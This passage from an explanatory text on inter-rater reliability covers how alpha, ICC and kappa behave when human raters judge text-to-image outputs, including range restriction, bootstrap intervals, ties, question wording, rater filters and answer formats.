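The raters are just as precise in the strong set, but the images are nearly alike. The ICC also drops, from 0.83 to 0.16, because the variance between images in its numerator shrinks while the variance within images stays at 0.333. When researchers pool all eight images in one study, alpha is 0.76 with the same ratings.

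Grant review provides a large real example. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analyzed scores across the full range of submissions and found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 for 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.37 for 72 proposals reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. When they kept only the best-rated proposals, the estimates were practically zero until the subset included about three quarters of all proposals. An earlier study, which other writers took as evidence that peer review is arbitrary, had found a reliability of zero using 25 NIH proposals, all of them funded.

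Part of that drop comes from how the proposals were selected. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best ones using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which also removes some of the random variation between averages. Images from a strong model have not been selected this way, so their coefficient need not fall as far. The researchers also found that with only two or three ratings per item, the standard methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero when the true value is higher. This problem applies directly to image studies.

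A narrow range of ratings can also lower the ICC in evaluations of AI systems. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters judged simulated consultations on 14 ordered scales and seven yes/no safety questions. The median ICC(2,1) was 0.45 for the scales but 0.19 for the safety questions, several of which nearly always received a yes. On whether the follow-up was appropriate, pairs of raters agreed 83% to 100% of the time, but the ICC was 0.33. As in the kappa paradox, the coefficient can be low despite high agreement when ratings vary little between items.

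As with kappa, a falling alpha from one generation of text-to-image models to the next does not show that raters have become less careful. Comparing alpha between sets of images is unreliable for the same reason. Fu and colleagues' alpha was lower on one of their two prompt sets, either because the raters were less precise there or because its images were more alike.

The value of 0.14 for the strong set means that a single rating there is a poor guide to which of the four images is best. It does not by itself show that the raters are unreliable. As with rare defects, researchers can test the raters on a deliberately mixed set, here with images from weak and strong models. Some formulas adjust a coefficient for a narrow range, but they assume that raters disagree equally at every level of quality. That assumption probably fails for grant scores, since Erosheva and colleagues found more disagreement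 about middling proposals than about those at the ends of the scale. It is also doubtful for images, because ratings near 5 have no room to vary upwards.

### Intervals from a bootstrap

An alpha from a few dozen images could have come out quite differently with other images. There is no general formula for its sampling distribution, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* points out, so researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times. The version in Marzi and colleagues' calculator works as follows:

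1. Draw images at random from the dataset, with repetition, until there are as many as in the original. Keep all the ratings of an image together.
2. Compute alpha for the new dataset.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

One draw from the mixed set might contain image B twice, images C and D once each, and image A not at all. Alpha for that draw is 0.66. Four images allow only 256 equally likely draws, so we can go through them all. The 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.00 to 0.85. Four images are far too few to establish agreement as high as the original alpha of 0.80.

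Hughes's cartilage data, from a real study with 323 items, give a more precise estimate of agreement than his small example with 12 items and four raters. The estimate for the cartilage data is 0.84, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.86. In the small example, alpha is 0.74, with an interval of 0.46 to 1.00, and leaving out a single disputed item raises alpha to 0.86.

Not all bootstrap procedures are reliable. Hughes resamples the items and recomputes the observed disagreement, but holds the expected disagreement fixed. He reports that this works well in simulations. It fails on the mixed set, where every image has the same observed disagreement, so every resample gives 0.80 and the interval has no width. Recomputing the expected disagreement as well avoids this. Hughes also tested the procedure that Krippendorff recommended and found that its 95% intervals were far too narrow, containing the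 true value only 74% of the time.

Resampling the images shows how much alpha depends on which images were chosen. It does not show how alpha would change with other raters, which matters when the same three people rated every image. If a dataset contains several images for each prompt, resampling whole prompts is safer, because images generated from the same difficult prompt tend to cause the same disagreements.

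### Different ratings with the same alpha

Even when alpha is estimated precisely, datasets with the same alpha can have very different patterns of agreement. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, constructed two hypothetical datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, the distances between annotations of the same item vary widely and overlap heavily with the distances expected by chance. In the other, both kinds of distance stay close to their averages and hardly overlap, so nearly every pair of annotations of the same item is closer than expected by chance. Alpha is the same for both datasets because it depends only on the ratio of the two average distances.

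Braylan and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the full distributions. It is the share of observed distances that are significantly smaller than chance distances, and it was 0.26 for the overlapping dataset and 0.98 for the other. They designed it for annotations with very many possible answers, such as translations or boxes drawn on images, and they warn that it understates agreement when there are few. A 1 to 5 scale allows only five different gaps between two ratings, so the measure is not a ready replacement for alpha on image ratings.

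The same problem is easy to produce on a rating scale. Suppose two raters score 16 images and differ by exactly one point on every image. Three images receive a 1 and a 2, five a 2 and a 3, five a 3 and a 4, and three a 4 and a 5. In another study, two raters agree exactly on 15 images, but one gives the last image a 1 and the other gives it a 5. Both studies can contain the same 32 ratings: three 1s, eight 2s, ten 3s, eight 4s and three 5s. In both, the average squared difference within images is then 1, the expected disagreement is 2.58, and alpha is 0.61.

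Those studies need different remedies. Raters who are always a point apart may need clearer descriptions of the scale. If raters disagree sharply on one image in sixteen, one of them may have clicked the wrong button or noticed a defect that the other missed, so someone should look at those images. A list of the gaps between raters' scores would show which problem a study has.

### Choosing a coefficient and reporting it

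The choice depends mainly on who rated what:

| Who rated the images | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, every image | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Three or more fixed raters, every image | ICC for absolute agreement, with the ICC for consistency beside it |
| Changing raters, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |

Interval alpha is a reasonable default for 1 to 5 scales, with ordinal alpha as a check when the steps are clearly unequal. Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, is less sensitive to lopsided ratings but needs the same caution as AC1. Rank correlation is a useful addition when only the order matters. Cronbach's alpha is a consistency ICC for averaged ratings, not a variant of Krippendorff's alpha. Because it describes averages, it rises with the number of raters even when they agree no better, as Kramer and colleagues caution.

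Whatever the coefficient, the paper should name the exact version, including the weights or the distance, and give an interval. James also recommends reporting how dispersed the labels are. For rating scales, the two most useful additions are the share of ratings at each point of the scale and the typical spread within an image. The spread can be a standard deviation, which is the square root of half the observed disagreement, or √(0.667/2) = 0.58 for the sets above. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports the ICC and alpha together with each rater's mean score, which reveals harsh raters, and the mean absolute deviation. The researchers broke down the deviation by condition and model to find where disagreement was concentrated.

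For the strong set, a paper could report an interval alpha of 0.14, the share of ratings that were 4s (58%) and 5s (33%), and the standard deviation of ratings of the same image (0.58 points). Readers would then know that the raters were usually within a point of each other and that the images were too similar for alpha to be high.

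## Agreement on side-by-side choices

When two raters must choose between two images and cannot call a tie, they either agree or disagree, whereas on a 1 to 5 scale they can nearly agree. Percent agreement on these choices then depends only on the share of raters who prefer each image in a pair.

### From a split of opinion to percent agreement

Let p be the share of raters who would prefer the first image of a pair. Two random raters both choose the first image with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so

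expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If 70% of raters prefer the first image, the expected agreement between two raters is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, or 58%. It falls to its minimum of 50% when raters are evenly split between the two images.

| Share who prefer the more popular image | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 77% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

The formula also works in reverse:

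p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Raters who guessed would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 65% is only a little higher, but it can mean that about 77% of raters prefer the same image.

That conversion assumes that opinion splits the same way on every pair. When the splits differ, expected agreement is the average over pairs, so very different studies can have the same agreement rate. For example, agreement is also 65% if all raters agree on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 70% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5). Two ratings per pair are too few to distinguish this case from one where every pair has the same split. With ten ratings per pair, the same split on every pair would produce many results near 8 to 2, while the mixed case would produce some results of 10 to 0 and others near 5 to 5.

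If 77% of raters prefer the same image in a pair, a randomly chosen rater has a 77% chance of agreeing with the majority but only a 65% chance of agreeing with a second randomly chosen rater.

### Labels for images and labels for models

How the researcher labels the two options affects kappa but not percent agreement. Suppose 90% of raters prefer model A's image to model B's on every pair. If the options are labelled by model, the agreement expected by chance is 82%.

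A researcher can code the answers by image, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which image counts as "first". About half of all answers are then "first", so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64.

The other way is to code each answer by the winning model. Now 90% of the answers are "A", so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Observed agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is 0.

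The votes are identical in both calculations. With model labels, the chance term already accounts for A's lead, so kappa measures only whether raters agree on which prompts B does better. Here A's lead is equally large on every prompt, so there are no such prompts to agree on. In 100 pairs, two raters would both choose A on 81, both choose B on one and disagree on 18. These counts are lopsided, much like the defect counts in the kappa paradox.

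Now suppose that 90% of raters prefer A's image on half of the prompts and 90% prefer B's on the other half.

| | A leads on every prompt | A leads on half, B on half |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa, labels name the image | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Kappa, labels name the model | 0 | 0.64 |
| Model A's win rate | 90% | 50% |

With model labels, the decisive win has a kappa of zero and the dead heat has a kappa of 0.64. In a large study without ties, this version of kappa equals

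variance of p across pairs / (average p × (1 − average p))

where p is now the share of raters who prefer model A's image on a pair. In the dead heat, p is 0.9 or 0.1, its variance is 0.16, and 0.16/0.25 gives 0.64.

Agreement on image labels shows whether another rater would pick the same image, which matters to anyone who trains an AI system on the individual choices. Agreement on model labels shows whether raters agree about which prompts favour which model, so it suits a benchmark that breaks its results down by prompt. To judge which model is better, readers need the win rate and its uncertainty, because neither kind of agreement shows this.

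Many studies randomize which image appears on the left separately for each rater. Two raters who always prefer the same image would then click the same side only about half the time, so researchers have to convert each click to the image it selected before computing agreement. Showing every rater the same layout makes this conversion unnecessary, but a shared habit of clicking left then raises agreement.

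### Why close models produce less agreement

The largest demonstration comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Human Preference Dataset v2. Its test set has 400 groups of images, each for a single prompt. Every group contains one image from each of nine models, and 100 groups also include a real photograph. Ten raters ranked the images in each group, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons. Nine images form 36 pairs and ten form 45, so the 400 groups contain 15,300 pairs, and the ten rankings of each group yield 153,000 comparisons in total.

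Those comparisons are not independent, because a rater who overlooks a defect in one image may rank it too high against all the others. The test set therefore holds much less information than 153,000 independent choices would, and confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole groups.

Agreement varied widely from one pair of models to another:

| Models compared | Agreement | Equivalent split if all pairs were alike |
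|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 96 to 4 |
| DALL·E 2 and GLIDE | 91.5% | 96 to 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% | 78 to 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% | 75 to 25 |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 74 to 26 |

The same pool of raters, with the same instructions, produced both the 93.1% and the 61.6% agreement. Wu and colleagues scored the models with their own automatic measure of human preference and found that agreement rose with the difference between two models' scores. On animation prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 27.5, version 1.4 scored 27.3 and GLIDE scored 23.3.

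A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a rater's impression of the difference between two images is the real difference plus a personal deviation, which comes from taste, attention and what the rater happens to notice. The rater picks whichever image seems better. If the personal deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Real difference | Share who prefer the better image | Expected agreement |
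|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

The raters are equally careful in every row, but the personal part of a rater's judgment often decides the choice when the real difference is small. Few raters deviate enough to reverse a large difference.

Annotators comparing two close models can agree more than 50% of the time even if the models are equal on average, because each model may do better on different prompts, for example by drawing a good hand where the other draws a bad one. The 65.2% agreement for the two versions of Stable Diffusion therefore doesn't mean that one of them won 78% of the votes.

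In the dataset, agreement also depended more on the gap in quality between models than on how good they were. FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP were both weak, and their images produced the least agreement. GLIDE scored lowest on the automatic measure, yet comparisons with it produced some of the highest agreement. As with ratings on a scale, agreement falls when the images are close in quality, whether they are all good or all bad.

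All nine models are now outdated, and their successors have fallen behind too. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), a test set for automatic judges, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 41.0% of its comparisons against newer models. The top four models were close, with win rates from 54.3% to 60.4%.

Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, also found that raters agreed less when the systems were similar. Their raters compared grids of eight images from three anonymous systems: A, B, and a smaller version of B. On prompts from real users, all three raters preferred the same grid, or all called the grids equal, for 52% of prompts when they compared A with either version of B. When they compared the two versions of B, this fell to 34%, and raters chose "the same" more than 36% of the time.

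The similarity of the two images also matters for automatic judges. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) separated pairs made by two different models from pairs made by one model. The best judge tested, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human majority on 79.7% of the different-model pairs and 70.4% of the same-model pairs. These figures compare a machine with people, but they fit the explanation that smaller visible differences make verdicts less predictable.

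In a blind test from August 2026 by Everypixel, a company that offers image models through its app, thirteen production professionals made 863 choices across 48 commercial scenes. Rebules (2026) reported in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that real photographs won 51.7% of the choices on photographic plausibility against GPT Image 2, with a confidence interval that included 50%. She wrote that weak models are easy to rank, but that people stop agreeing on which image is better once models are good enough.

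A win rate near 50% does not establish the first half of that claim, though it is plausible. The professionals may have split evenly on each scene, or they may all have preferred the photograph in about half of the scenes and the generated image in the rest. Agreement would be about 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. The second half of the claim holds when a weak model is compared with a strong one, but not when two weak models are compared.

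### Ties

A tie option lets raters avoid a meaningless choice between two equally good images. It also adds a way for them to disagree, because one rater can call a tie where another picks a winner.

When there is no real difference between two images, two raters who must pick one agree 50% of the time. If each rater instead calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks at random, they agree with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2, which is 37.5% at t = 0.5. Allowing ties raises agreement on such a pair only when t is greater than two thirds.

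*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) used 400 image pairs to compare image models before and after extra training. Where both raters chose an image, agreement averaged 83.8%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, calculated with each answer converted to the model it favoured and ties as a third label. The two figures are easy to combine wrongly because only kappa includes ties.

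The 83.8% agreement and the kappa are calculated from different data. Three raters judged each of the 400 image pairs, which gives 1,200 comparisons between two raters. The 83.8% covers only the 1,057 comparisons in which neither rater called a tie, while the kappa covers all 1,200. Raw agreement across all 1,200 was 75.6%, so this is the figure that should be reported with the kappa.

The published counts also imply that rater 1 called 48 ties, rater 2 called 7 and rater 3 called 27. Rater 1 called a tie on six of rater 2's seven, so these two seem to have found the same pairs close and differed mainly in how close a pair had to be before they called a tie.

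*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that individual raters called ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and that those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggested that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Frequent ties also give less information about how a rater ranks the images, which could lower agreement with the consensus even if the rater sees the images as others do.

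Researchers can treat a tie as a separate category, as a halfway point between the two images, or as missing data. If a tie is a halfway point, quadratic weights count a disagreement between raters who chose opposite images four times as heavily as one between a rater who chose an image and a rater who chose a tie. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used quadratic weights for choices between a correct image and a more typical-looking wrong one. Kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.41 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.68.

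The votes in Li and colleagues' study show how much these decisions matter. They report the 0.49 below, and the other figures are calculated from their counts and win rates.

| Treatment of ties | Kappa, labels name the model | Kappa, labels name the image |
|---|---|---|
| Third category | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Halfway point, quadratic weights | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Left out | about 0.6 | 0.68 |

The same three people's votes on the same images can thus give a kappa anywhere from 0.49 to 0.68. Model labels give the lower values because the newly trained models won about 70% of the votes, with ties counted as half a win. If about 70% of raters had preferred the trained model on every pair, two raters who both chose an image would have agreed about 60% of the time. They agreed 83.8% of the time, so they must often have agreed on which prompts the older model handled better.

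Ties also affect win rates. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 raters compared images from a method that rewrites prompts for an image model with images from rival methods. They judged aesthetics and consistency with the original prompt separately, across 2,000 prompts. The researchers took the majority verdict for each prompt, then repeated the evaluation on the same image pairs without the tie option.

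| Rival and question | Win / tie / loss (%) | Ties count as half | Ties left out | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist, aesthetics | 54 / 22 / 24 | 65.0% | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| VisualPrompter, aesthetics | 48 / 18 / 34 | 57.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o with examples, aesthetics | 53 / 17 / 30 | 61.5% | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| Promptist, consistency | 36 / 37 / 27 | 54.5% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VisualPrompter, consistency | 39 / 32 / 29 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 55.7% |
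| GPT-4o with examples, consistency | 42 / 23 / 35 | 53.5% | 54.5% | 53.5% |

Counting each tie as half a win predicts the forced-choice result to within a point in all six rows. Leaving ties out overstates the lead in every row, by up to four points. In this study, the tied prompts split almost evenly when raters had to choose, as expected if raters saw little difference. The tie option therefore hardly changed the ranking, but it showed which verdicts were close.

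Some studies add degrees of preference, such as "much better" and "somewhat better". Arabzadeh and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for all five answers, then again after merging the degrees to leave three answers (one side, the other side or a tie). Merging cannot lower percent agreement. On user prompts, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.41, which means much of the disagreement was about how much better one side was. On short photo captions, kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.56, because merging also raised chance agreement.

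### Figures from recent preference sets

Hu and colleagues reported the highest recent figure, 95.3% agreement on text-to-image pairs. This figure covers a selected set of pairs, so it doesn't show that people agree far more now than they did in 2023.

To select the pairs, the researchers first had nine AI judges compare each pair in both orders and discarded the easy pairs, on which at least 90% of the verdicts matched. Three professional raters then judged each remaining pair on a seven-point preference scale. The researchers removed pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, the average was near the middle of the scale, or the majority verdict was a tie. About half of the pairs remained. The 95.3% figure also excludes ties. Dropping the easy pairs probably lowered agreement, while the later steps raised it.

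Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree can produce high agreement by itself. Suppose that for every pair, 77% of people prefer one image and 23% prefer the other. Three raters would be unanimous on about 47% of pairs. If a researcher keeps only those, agreement in the dataset is 100%, although a fourth rater would still disagree with nearly a quarter of the verdicts.

The raters' answers were not fully independent either. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* explains that the company that supplied the raters flagged disagreements automatically, and human reviewers then examined them and corrected judgements where they thought it necessary. This may well improve the labels for testing automatic judges, the dataset's purpose, but it makes the 95.3% figure unsuitable as an estimate of how often two people agree on an ordinary pair of images.

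In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (August 2026), raters compared images rendered from language models' written ideas. Each of the 160 pairs received three judgements, which were unanimous for 73.8% of pairs. Two pairs had no majority, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.69. Pairwise agreement was therefore about 82%, compared with 75.6% for Li and colleagues when ties count as a label.

| Source | Pairs or prompts | Agreement | Treatment of ties |
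|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 pairs after selection | 95.3% | Left out |
| *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* | 160 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 | Third label |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | 400 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 | Third label |
| *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* | 2,000 prompts | Fleiss' kappa 0.40 (aesthetics), 0.43 (consistency) | Tie option offered |

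The difference between 0.69 and 0.49 comes partly from chance agreement. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.42 for the 160 pairs and 0.52 for the 400, where one side won far more often. With chance agreement of 0.52, the 0.69 would have been about 0.63. The rest comes from how often the raters gave the same answer, which depends on the images as well as the raters.

Readers can make such adjustments themselves if a study reports each model's share of the votes and how often each pair of raters chose the same image, chose different images, agreed on a tie, or disagreed about whether there was a tie.

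## How questions, formats and rater selection change agreement

Agreement also depends on how researchers word the question, whom they let answer it and what form the answer takes. Each of these choices can change a coefficient considerably. Sometimes a new design makes raters judge more alike, but sometimes it only changes the spread of their answers, which is enough to change alpha.

### Wording

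Otani and colleagues tested wording in a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Workers rated 200 images, each shown with a caption, for fidelity and prompt alignment. Half of the images came from Stable Diffusion, and half were real photographs from COCO Captions, a standard dataset of photographs with human-written captions. Each worker could rate at most 40 images, so a few fast workers could not dominate the results.

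Design A used typical labels for a five-point scale and asked about the image's general quality. Design B was more specific. For fidelity it asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and for alignment its labels described how much was wrong, as in "Has a few minor discrepancies". Krippendorff's alpha rose on both questions:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.18 | 0.39 |
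| Prompt alignment | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The alignment result is the better evidence that precise labels improve agreement, because both designs asked about the match between image and caption. When a label mentions minor discrepancies, every rater knows roughly what that point on the scale means.

For fidelity, design B also changed the question to whether an image looks real. Half the images were photographs, so this question split the set into two groups. Under design B the photographs averaged 4.43 and the generated images 2.83. As with the mixed set of images, such a gap raises alpha even if raters are no more precise. Part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.39 therefore probably came from the mix of images, and a study of generated images alone might have found a smaller gain. The gap between photographs and generated images would also be smaller with current models, since the professionals in Everypixel's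 test showed no clear preference for real photographs.

The photographs also complicate a comparison in the main study, where Otani and colleagues used design B to rate images from four models on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Fidelity alpha | Alignment alpha | Photographs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions (1,000) | 0.41 | 0.48 | Yes |
| PartiPrompts (1,337) | 0.21 | 0.40 | No |
| DrawBench (200) | 0.13 | 0.19 | No |

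DrawBench contains deliberately hard prompts, with long texts, rare words and misspellings. The researchers suggested that agreement fell there because the images were harder to judge. For fidelity, the lack of photographs is at least as good an explanation. On COCO Captions, the variance of the average fidelity scores across the five sources (four models and the photographs) was 0.89. Without the photographs it would have been 0.24, close to the 0.17 on PartiPrompts and 0.16 on DrawBench.

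The researchers' explanation is more plausible for alignment. PartiPrompts also had no photographs, yet its alignment alpha was 0.40, so something else must have lowered DrawBench's to 0.19. Hard prompts are the most obvious explanation, but the DrawBench workers also spent less time, a median of 14 seconds per image compared with 18 on the other two sets.

### Filters on who may rate

Otani and colleagues also gave design B to four groups of workers with different entry requirements. All workers had to be adults and accept that some images might be offensive. The experience filter required more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The location filter limited participation to workers in five English-speaking countries, and the skill test had three simple questions. "Masters" are workers whom Mechanical Turk recognizes for good performance. Three workers rated each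 image.

| Filters | Fidelity alpha | Alignment alpha | Median time | Fidelity score, generated images | Fidelity score, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location and skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least filtered group worked fastest, agreed least, and scored the generated images about a point higher than the other groups did. The researchers suspected inattention. If some of this group's ratings were automatic 5s and the rest resembled those of the group with the location filter, the average for generated images implies that 45% of the ratings were automatic (0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 2.83 = 3.81), while the average for photographs implies 61%. This explanation is too simple, since the two estimates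 should match, but inattention on this scale could explain most of the difference in scores.

Careless ratings of this kind add bias as well as noise. They inflated Stable Diffusion's score and shrank its gap with real photographs from 1.6 points to about 1. Collecting more ratings from the same group would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. All four groups still ranked the photographs above the generated images.

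Workers with long experience and a 99% approval rate were evidently not always attentive. The location filter greatly raised agreement on fidelity, even though judging whether an image looks real takes little English, so it probably removed careless workers as well as those who could not read the captions. The skill test, which included a question about the worker's first language, raised agreement on alignment but not on fidelity, as expected if it mainly selected people who understood the captions better.

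Each row comes from a single round of ratings, without confidence intervals, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.37 is too small to interpret, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.53 is hard to attribute to chance. Otani and colleagues chose Masters for their main study because the skill test left too few workers and slowed data collection. They also acknowledged that the criteria for Master status are unclear. Researchers who recruit more broadly should not expect to reproduce a coefficient obtained from Masters.

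### Four formats for one question

Wiles and colleagues asked raters how well an image matches its prompt, using four answer formats. Three raters judged each item, and the work took 40 people 2,675 hours. The researchers resampled half of the 2,000 prompts from existing collections, including prompts people had typed into image generators, to cover more kinds of content. The other half, the skill set, tested particular skills such as counting or colour, often with short prompts like "1 cat and 3 dogs".

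Krippendorff's alpha for the three formats that judge one image at a time was:

| Model | Resampled: words | Resampled: scale | Resampled: yes/no | Skill set: words | Skill set: scale | Skill set: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Muse | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
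| **Average** | **0.76** | **0.64** | **0.66** | **0.69** | **0.58** | **0.73** |

The researchers concluded that word marking and yes/no questions are more reliable than the scale, which holds on average but not in every case. On the resampled prompts, raters agreed more on the scale than on the yes/no questions for both Muse and SDXL. Word marking had the highest average agreement on one prompt set and yes/no questions had the highest on the other, so neither is the best format in general.

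The two detailed formats give more precise scores because they combine many small judgements about each image. The prompt for the cartoon cat has 20 words, so one careless mark changes the word score by only 5% of its range, whereas a small change of mind about severity moves a 1 to 5 rating by one point, or 25% of the range. However, word marking took raters about 30 seconds longer per image than the scale.

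The lowest value in the table, 0.36, is for ratings of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the scale. Wiles and colleagues attribute it to the model's poorer images. A narrow range of ratings, another possible cause, does not explain it, because the ratings for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were about as spread out as those for the other three models. When converted to a range from 0 to 1, the ratings for all four models had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25.

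For side-by-side choices, alpha ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. It was below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 comparisons (six pairs of models, each on two prompt sets), and five of those six used the resampled prompts.

### The format can change the winner

The formats also produced different rankings. For each pair of models, Wiles and colleagues named a winner only if the difference was significant at p < 0.001. On the skill set, all four formats gave the same result for five of the six pairs. For the remaining pair, three formats favoured Muse over SDXL and side-by-side choices showed no significant difference. The resampled prompts gave a much less orderly picture:

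| Models compared | Word marking | Scale | Yes/no questions | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen and Muse | Muse | none | none | Imagen |
| Imagen and SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | none | Imagen |
| Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 | Imagen | Imagen |
| Muse and SDXL | none | SDXL | none | none |
| Muse and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | Muse | Muse | Muse |
| SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | none | SDXL | SDXL |

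In the first three rows, different formats gave significant results in opposite directions. We cannot use agreement among the raters to decide which result to believe. For example, word marking favoured Stable Diffusion 1.5 over Imagen, while yes/no questions favoured Imagen. Raters agreed reasonably well within each format, with alphas of 0.81 and 0.66 for the two models' images under word marking, and 0.68 and 0.66 under yes/no questions.

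All three contradictions involve Imagen, and "unsure" answers may partly explain this. On the resampled prompts, 44% of the word-marking ratings for Imagen were "unsure", compared with 20% for SDXL and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Every model received the same prompts, so ambiguous prompts alone cannot explain the difference. When this many answers are "unsure", a model's score can depend heavily on how the researchers count them.

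Some prompts were hard to judge in any format. Raters may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, or may have different ideas of "a futuristic sculpture". When the researchers kept only prompts on which raters were consistent, the formats conflicted less, but this also removed potentially useful prompts. Even on the remaining prompts, scores from the three single-image formats predicted the side-by-side choice for only about 70% of pairs.

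### Why comparisons agree less in one study and more in another

Researchers often choose side-by-side comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable. *TIT-Score* (2025), a benchmark for long prompts, used comparisons with a tie option because its designers considered rating scales too subjective for such prompts. Wiles and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons are less reliable, but a comparison can raise or lower agreement depending on the pair.

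A simple model shows why. Suppose that a rating combines the image's real quality, the rater's general harshness and some residual error. Harshness cancels in a comparison because it affects both images equally. However, any quality that the two images share cancels as well. If a prompt is hard for every model, both images will probably be poor, and the raters have only the smaller difference between them to go on. In terms of the intraclass correlation:

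single ratings = V / (V + H + R)

differences between two images = V(1 − r) / (V(1 − r) + R)

Here V is the variance in real quality between images, H the variance in harshness between raters and R the residual variance. The correlation r describes how closely the qualities of the two images in a pair go together. With V = 0.6, H = 0.2 and R = 0.2, the results are:

| What raters judge | Agreement |
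|---|---|
| Single images | 0.60 |
| Pairs of unrelated images (r = 0) | 0.75 |
| Pairs with moderately related quality (r = 0.5) | 0.60 |
| Pairs with closely related quality (r = 0.8) | 0.38 |

The model is an approximation, because real raters only pick a winner or a tie, but it fits the study by Wiles and colleagues, in which each pair of images came from the same prompt. They found that counting, text and complex language were difficult in every single-image format, which suggests that images from the same prompt tended to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, three raters can easily agree to give two correct images of a red motorcycle a 5 each, but they have no basis for agreeing on which one matches the prompt better.

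Agreement is higher when the images in a pair differ greatly in quality. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people decided which of two images better matched its own caption. Agreement was 95% and Cohen's kappa was 0.85. The researchers attributed the high agreement partly to pairs whose earlier ratings were far apart, such as 1 and 4.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the May 2026 study of aesthetic judgement, compared ratings with choices, using existing Chinese paintings instead of generated images. Fifteen experts were split into three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings in its own category. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, the same experts compared 612 pairs of these paintings on the same five qualities.

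The researchers used several measures of agreement:

| Measure | Choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts gave the same answer on a pair | 42.4% | 28.7% |

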